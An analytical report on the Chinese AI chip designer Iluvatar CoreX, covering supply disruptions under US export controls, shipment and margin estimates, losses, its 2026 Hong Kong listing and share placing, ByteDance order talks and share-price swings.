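| February 2025 | Iluvatar's packaging interruption ends |
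| May to July 2025 | Iluvatar faces uncertainty over US design software |

The January rule can't have started the interruption, which had begun two months earlier. TSMC's halt is a more plausible cause. If TSMC was packaging Iluvatar's chips as well as making them, a halt would have affected packaging immediately, because packaging is one of the last steps before delivery. The phrase "alternative foundry" also suggests a foundry had been doing the work before. But Caixin's digests don't connect the interruption to TSMC or to any particular US measure, and a commercial dispute or a shortage of packaging capacity could also explain the timing.

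The change of supplier may have required technical work as well as a new contract. A packaging company needs a base whose wiring matches both the processor and the memory, and it has to test whether the finished assembly survives repeated heating and cooling. Three months would be quick for a completely new package, so Iluvatar may have started preparing earlier, or the replacement may have used a similar design.

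Sales are only a rough measure of the damage. Despite the interruption, Iluvatar's revenue in the first half of 2025 rose 64 per cent from a year earlier, to 324 million yuan. The company may have sold chips from stock. Revenue rose to about 710 million yuan in the second half, and some of that could have come from orders the company was unable to fill earlier.

Iluvatar CoreX states in its annual report for 2025 that no shortage had a material adverse effect on it that year. An interruption could still have occurred, because up to half of the affected period fell in 2024 and the company had ten months after February to catch up. A delay can also cost money and annoy customers without changing a year's results enough to count as material.

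The US government restricted sales of chip design (EDA) software to China in May 2025 and lifted the restrictions in July. According to Caixin's digests, Iluvatar was unsure during this time whether it could keep using tools from its main suppliers, which are American, and decided to prioritize vendors from other countries.

A short loss of access to EDA software has little effect on chips already in production, but it puts the next design at risk. Engineers must check a design repeatedly before sending it to a foundry, and an error found after manufacturing can delay the chip by months. Switching to different software is also slow, because the foundry has to supply data about its process in a form the new software can use, and engineers have to confirm that the new software's results are reliable.

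### Controls on chips and controls on companies

The performance limits apply to a chip whoever designed it, so even a company that isn't on the Entity List can't order a chip above the limits without a licence. The Entity List names particular organisations, and a supplier needs a licence to send them controlled technology, often including items that it could freely sell to another Chinese buyer. A listed company can therefore lose access to a foundry even for a slow chip.

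In October 2023, the Bureau added 13 Chinese entities involved in advanced computing chips to the list. They belonged to Biren and Moore Threads, two of Iluvatar's closest competitors. Iluvatar was not added. The licence requirement for these 13 also applies to some goods made outside the United States with US technology, including most of what an advanced foundry could offer.

Coverage of Iluvatar's share offering in late 2025 and early 2026 discusses sanctions as a risk to its suppliers and access to technology, but does not describe the company itself as a listed entity. This is only indirect evidence of its status, and the Bureau can add a company to the list at any time. Adding Iluvatar would do the most harm at the steps where it still uses foreign suppliers, and would matter less for card assembly or for a Chinese foundry that already works with listed customers such as Huawei.

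### Suppliers and Chinese foundry capacity

Iluvatar's largest supplier accounted for 32.9 per cent of its purchases in 2025 and the five largest for 57.0 per cent, according to the annual report. A supplier's share of purchases is a poor guide to how much the company needs it, because an EDA licence may cost much less than a year's supply of wafers, but the company can't finish its next chip without one.

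Iluvatar responds by using more than one vendor. This is easier for circuit boards, which a company can often buy from two factories at the same time, than for processors. Each foundry has its own rules for the size and spacing of transistors and wires. To use a second foundry, a company has to redo much of the processor's physical layout, test it again and pay for a new set of masks, the patterned plates used to print the circuit.

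Iluvatar has probably had to use a Chinese foundry for the Tiangai 300. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, and the Tiangai 300 was a third faster in Iluvatar's training demonstration. Even if the H100 used its arithmetic units only half as efficiently as the Tiangai 300 did, the Iluvatar card would have a TPP of about 10,500, or more than 5,200 per processor if it contains two. Both figures are above 4,800, so TSMC would need a US licence to make the chip for Iluvatar.

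The most obvious Chinese candidate is SMIC, the country's largest foundry. Hugh Chen discusses SMIC's position in a December 2025 opinion article, republished by FT中文网 as *Hong Kong chip frenzy enters AI lane with Iluvatar IPO*. Chen writes that US sanctions in late 2024 effectively cut Chinese AI chip companies off from TSMC and that many moved production to mainland foundries, but does not say which foundry Iluvatar uses.

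According to Chen, SMIC has two disadvantages. US restrictions hold it to about 7nm, while TSMC has begun making 2nm chips. An Iluvatar chip made at SMIC would use roughly the same manufacturing generation as the Tiangai 100, so any improvement would have to come from a larger processor, a better design or several processors in one package. SMIC also can't buy enough advanced equipment to expand its 7nm production freely. Its capacity usually goes to bigger customers such as Huawei, and smaller firms often have to look elsewhere. Iluvatar could therefore be short of wafers even with a competitive design and willing buyers.

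Chinese packaging may be easier to secure. Tongfu Microelectronics, a large Chinese packaging company, was a cornerstone investor in Iluvatar's share offering, according to the Hong Kong financial site Finet. Cornerstone investors commit to buying shares before an offering opens. The investment gives Tongfu an interest in Iluvatar's success, but doesn't show that Tongfu packages Iluvatar's chips.

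US export controls have helped Iluvatar sell its chips, although they also make the chips harder to produce. The Next Web's *Iluvatar CoreX seeks to raise $850m* argues that two years of tightening restrictions gave Chinese chipmakers a captive market, which Beijing's subsidies had not done. Iluvatar's Chinese competitors have also benefited, and they want the same scarce foundry capacity.

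## Customers, the Hong Kong listing and the results since

Iluvatar had served more than 340 customers by the end of 2025 and more than 380 by the end of June 2026. These totals are cumulative, so they include any customer that bought a few cards years ago and nothing since. In its annual report, Iluvatar CoreX lists customers in finance, healthcare, transport, education, scientific research and internet services, among other fields. It also mentions a genomics company, universities and leading hospitals, but doesn't name them. BAAI is the best-documented user, but Iluvatar supplied the cards for that project and it may not have been an ordinary sale.

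Government bodies may be more important customers than this list suggests. Until June 2026, Iluvatar had mainly supplied government procurement projects, according to an unnamed source in a Reuters story that Business Recorder published as *ByteDance in talks with China's Iluvatar CoreX to purchase AI chips* (2026). The source's account is compatible with the list because most large hospitals and universities in China are public.

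Iluvatar's largest customer accounted for 16.1 per cent of its revenue in 2025, or about 166 million yuan. The five largest together accounted for 43.0 per cent, or about 444 million yuan.

### Shipments and revenue per unit

Iluvatar says it shipped about 7,800 units in 2022, 12,700 in 2023 and 16,800 in 2024. Its annual report gives a rise of 168.5 per cent for 2025, which implies about 45,100 units.

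Revenue from these products rose from 369.6 million yuan in 2024 to 922.6 million in 2025. Revenue per unit fell 7 per cent, from about 22,000 yuan to about 20,500, mainly because of a change in what customers bought rather than discounting.

The annual report doesn't say how many of the units were training chips, but its growth rates are enough to work it out. Shipments of training chips rose 131.5 per cent and shipments of inference chips 194.8 per cent. The total could rise 168.5 per cent only if inference chips made up about 58 per cent of the units in 2024. The unit numbers in the table follow from that share:

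| | Training, 2024 | Training, 2025 | Inference, 2024 | Inference, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units (estimate) | 7,000 | 16,200 | 9,800 | 28,900 |
| Revenue, million yuan | 269.4 | 583.7 | 100.2 | 338.9 |
| Revenue per unit, yuan (estimate) | 38,600 | 36,100 | 10,200 | 11,700 |
| Gross margin | 60.2% | 64.2% | 46.7% | 39.2% |
| Gross profit per unit, yuan (estimate) | 23,200 | 23,200 | 4,800 | 4,600 |

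The brokerage Huatai Securities put the average price of a Zhikai chip at 12,000 yuan, close to the 11,700 in the table. If each type had kept its 2024 revenue per unit, the shift towards inference chips alone would have lowered the overall average to about 20,400 yuan, almost exactly the actual figure.

In 2025, Iluvatar earned about five times as much gross profit (revenue minus the cost of making the goods) on each Tiangai training chip as on each Zhikai inference chip. At that ratio, it has to sell about five Zhikai chips to replace the profit from each Tiangai chip in a lost order.

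Part of the growth in training chip sales came from clearing old stock. The annual report cites "accelerated sales of TG Gen 1 inventories", meaning the Tiangai 100, along with demand for the newer Tiangai 150. It attributes the higher training margin to higher prices, yet revenue per training unit fell by about 6 per cent. Both could be true if the company charged more for the Tiangai 150 while selling off the Tiangai 100 cheaply. The average cost of a training unit also fell, by about 16 per cent, possibly because Iluvatar had already written down the value of its old chips. In that case, some of the improvement in margin will end once the old stock is sold.

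Iluvatar says it cut prices to win market share and clear stock, but revenue per inference unit rose by about 15 per cent. A shift towards a more expensive version of the chip would explain this, and also why the cost of each unit rose faster than its price.

### The loss in 2025

Iluvatar lost 1,003.7 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of 1,033.6 million. Its gross profit of 558.0 million didn't cover the 974.2 million it spent on research and development, let alone administration and sales.

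The company prefers an adjusted loss of 437.7 million yuan, which excludes 526.1 million yuan of share-based payments and 39.9 million yuan of listing expenses. Share-based payments are the estimated value of shares and options given to staff. They use no cash, but they are still a cost to the other shareholders, whose stake in the company shrinks. The listing expenses are easier to ignore because a company normally lists only once. The adjusted loss was 32 per cent smaller than in 2024, while the unadjusted loss was 12 per cent larger.

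Operations used 1,161.6 million yuan of cash during the year, well over twice the adjusted loss. A growing chip company pays for parts long before its customers pay for finished cards, and Iluvatar's inventory doubled to 710 million yuan.

Other Chinese chip designers also lost money in 2025. Moore Threads lost 1.02 billion yuan and MetaX lost 781 million, according to Lee's *700 million yuan paper profit underpins turnaround*. Both increased revenue faster than Iluvatar did. Cambricon, a larger rival, made a profit of 2.06 billion yuan.

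### The Hong Kong listing

Iluvatar sold about 25.43 million new shares at HK$144.60 each in its listing on 8 January 2026. This raised about HK$3.68 billion, or HK$3.48 billion after costs, and valued the company at about HK$36.8 billion, roughly 30 times its 2025 revenue.

Cornerstone investors took 43 per cent of the offer, for about HK$1.58 billion. Besides Tongfu, the packaging company, they included the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, the Swiss bank UBS, the AI software company 4Paradigm and the fund manager China Asset Management (Hong Kong), Finet reported. Iluvatar set aside a tenth of the offer for the Hong Kong public, who applied for 414 times as many shares as were available, according to the financial site etnet. Someone who applied for the minimum of 100 shares had a 7 per cent chance of getting them.

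Zhitong Finance (2026) reported that the shares opened at HK$190.20 on the first day, 31.5 per cent above the offer price. The offering covered only 10 per cent of the company, and cornerstone investors held much of that, so a fairly small amount of buying could move the price a lot.

The company planned to spend about 80 per cent of the listing proceeds on research and development, 10 per cent on sales and marketing, and 10 per cent on general needs. The proceeds would have covered more than two and a half years of operating cash outflow at the 2025 rate. In the first half of 2026, however, operations used 2,785.6 million yuan in cash, nearly as much as the listing had raised.

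### The ByteDance talks

On 15 June 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was in talks to buy Iluvatar chips. Two unnamed sources said they expected Iluvatar to ship at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance during the year, mostly for inference, as ByteDance expands its chatbot Doubao. Iluvatar would become ByteDance's third major Chinese supplier of such chips, after Huawei and Cambricon. The sources said the terms could still change, and neither company responded to Reuters.

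Three days later, Lv and Chen (2026) also gave the figure of 50,000 in *ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say*, citing industry sources. They added that the talks covered both Zhikai and Tiangai chips. The second report makes the figure somewhat more credible, but the two news organisations may have spoken to the same people.

An order of this size would exceed the roughly 45,100 chips of all kinds that Iluvatar shipped in 2025 and be about 1.7 times its inference shipments. At Huatai's price of 12,000 yuan per chip, it would be worth 600 million yuan, or about two-thirds of the company's 2025 chip revenue. A large internet company is a more demanding buyer than most public bodies because it can compare chips on its own services and switch suppliers if it is dissatisfied.

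The interim results, published ten weeks after the Reuters story, do not mention ByteDance or an order on this scale. Inventory rose from 710 million to 1,968 million yuan in six months, which is consistent with Iluvatar preparing for a very large order. But advance payments from customers fell from 127 million to 54 million yuan, so no big buyer had put down a large deposit by the end of June. Even with a signed contract, Iluvatar would need enough foundry and packaging capacity to fill it.

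Huatai expected Iluvatar to ship more than 100,000 chips in 2026 and bring in 3.04 billion yuan in revenue. To reach that revenue, the company would need about 2.09 billion yuan in the second half, more than twice its first-half revenue.

### The July share placing

In July, Iluvatar sold another 14.857 million new shares to a small group of investors at HK$476 a share, 15 per cent below the last closing price of HK$560. The placing raised HK$7.07 billion, almost twice as much as the listing, in return for 5.5 per cent of the company.

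Hong Kong generally bars newly listed companies from issuing more shares for six months. Iluvatar signed the placing agreement on 9 July, a day after that period ended. Cao (2026) reported in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* that Iluvatar's shares soared that day, although a discounted share sale often pushes a price down. A Huatai subsidiary was one of the four banks that arranged the sale, which is a reason for some caution about the forecast Huatai made a few weeks earlier.

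The plans for this money were quite different from those in January. Lee reports that about 60 per cent, or HK$4.22 billion, was for buying materials and components and making supplies more secure. The company said that memory and some other parts were scarce and that it had to buy them early.

### What produced the first-half profit

Iluvatar's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 945.7 million yuan, nearly three times that of a year earlier. The company reported a profit of 106.3 million yuan, compared with a loss of 609.3 million. The profit came from an investment in another company's shares.

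During the half-year, Iluvatar paid 100 million yuan for about 0.27 per cent of SJ Semiconductor, an advanced packaging company listed in Shanghai. A stake this small gives Iluvatar no control over SJ Semiconductor's packaging capacity. By 30 June, the stake was worth 855.9 million yuan. Accounting rules required Iluvatar to count the increase as profit, although it could not yet sell the shares because they were in a lock-up period. Its investment gains totalled 760.2 million yuan. Without them, it would have lost 654 million yuan.

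Iluvatar CoreX also reports an adjusted profit of 246.0 million yuan. As in the annual report, it leaves out share-based payments and listing expenses, but it keeps the investment gain. The table removes that gain and then some other unusual items, one after another:

| Million yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported result | −609.3 | 106.3 |
| Company's adjusted result | −299.8 | 246.0 |
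| Also without investment gains and losses | −299.5 | −514.2 |
| Also without currency losses | −295.5 | −418.2 |
| Also without inventory write-downs and the loss on server components | −294.5 | −174.9 |

Iluvatar lost much less overall than a year earlier, but its loss on server components is hard to dismiss as a one-off. It had bought the components for its own use for about 186 million yuan, then sold them to certain customers for 14.8 million. The company says it accepted the loss to support long-term relationships and future business. Its sales in Hong Kong exactly equalled its component sales, so the buyers were apparently there.

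If the same customers also bought Iluvatar's chips, the cheap components were in effect a discount on those chips. Counting the loss against chip sales would cut the gross margin on chips from 43.9 per cent to about 25 per cent. The interim results don't identify the customers or explain why Iluvatar sold the components so cheaply. The company's total gross profit was about 162 million yuan, almost the same as a year earlier, although revenue nearly tripled.

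Inference chips brought in 654.2 million yuan, seven and a half times as much as a year earlier. Iluvatar attributes the increase to demand and to an improved version of Zhikai that sold at a higher price. Training chips brought in 261.9 million, which was 38 per cent more than in the first half of 2025 but a third less than in the second half. The drop from the second half may have come from customers waiting for the Tiangai 300, which came out in July, or from a shortage of chips.

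At the end of June, customers owed Iluvatar 1,237.7 million yuan, more than its revenue for the whole half-year. Most of the bills were less than a year old, so the amount owed isn't a sign that customers were refusing to pay. But the company had to fund its growth with other money while it waited, and its bank and other borrowings rose from 1.0 billion to 2.7 billion yuan in six months.

### The share price after the autumn sell-off

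In September, Iluvatar gave shareholders two new shares for each one they held. This tripled the number of shares without changing the value of anyone's holding, so earlier prices have to be divided by three to compare them with later ones. The early September price below comes from Now Finance's *09903 天數智芯 個股報價*, the later September price from 每日经济新闻's *港股天数智芯午后涨超8%* (2026), and the 20 November price from the trading platform Webull. The last two prices are based on 东方财富网's *半导体板块走强 天数智芯(09903)盘中涨超22%* (2026), which gives the price on 27 November and the rise from the previous close.

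| Date in 2026 | Price at the time, HK$ | Adjusted price, HK$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January, offer price | 144.60 | 48.20 |
| 8 January, opening price | 190.20 | 63.40 |
| 8 July, close before the placing | 560.00 | 186.67 |
| July placing price | 476.00 | 158.67 |
| Early September, during trading | 338.40 | 112.80 |
| 29 September, during trading | 117.40 | 117.40 |
| 20 November, close | 52.20 | 52.20 |
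| 26 November, close | 42.40 | 42.40 |
| 27 November, during trading | 51.35 | 51.35 |

The shares peaked at HK$887.50, or HK$295.83 after adjustment. By 26 November they had fallen 86 per cent from that peak and were 12 per cent below the January offer price. Investors in the July placing had lost 73 per cent. The company's market value was about HK$34 billion, less than at the listing, even though it had raised another HK$7 billion since.

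Iluvatar's shares fell about 25 per cent on the morning of 19 November, the largest fall described in that month's coverage. 每日经济新闻 reported that the Chinese chip designers Hygon, MetaX and Moore Threads each lost more than 10 per cent. But the foundries Hua Hong and SMIC rose, according to 东方财富网's *半导体港股冰火两重天* (2026). The tighter US rule on foundry orders from Chinese designers took effect the same day. It could have hurt the designers and helped Chinese foundries, but the timing alone doesn't establish that it caused the fall.

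The shares were down another 6.7 per cent by late morning on 4 December, as chip stocks fell across the Hong Kong market, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股芯片股走弱 天数智芯跌近7%* (2026).
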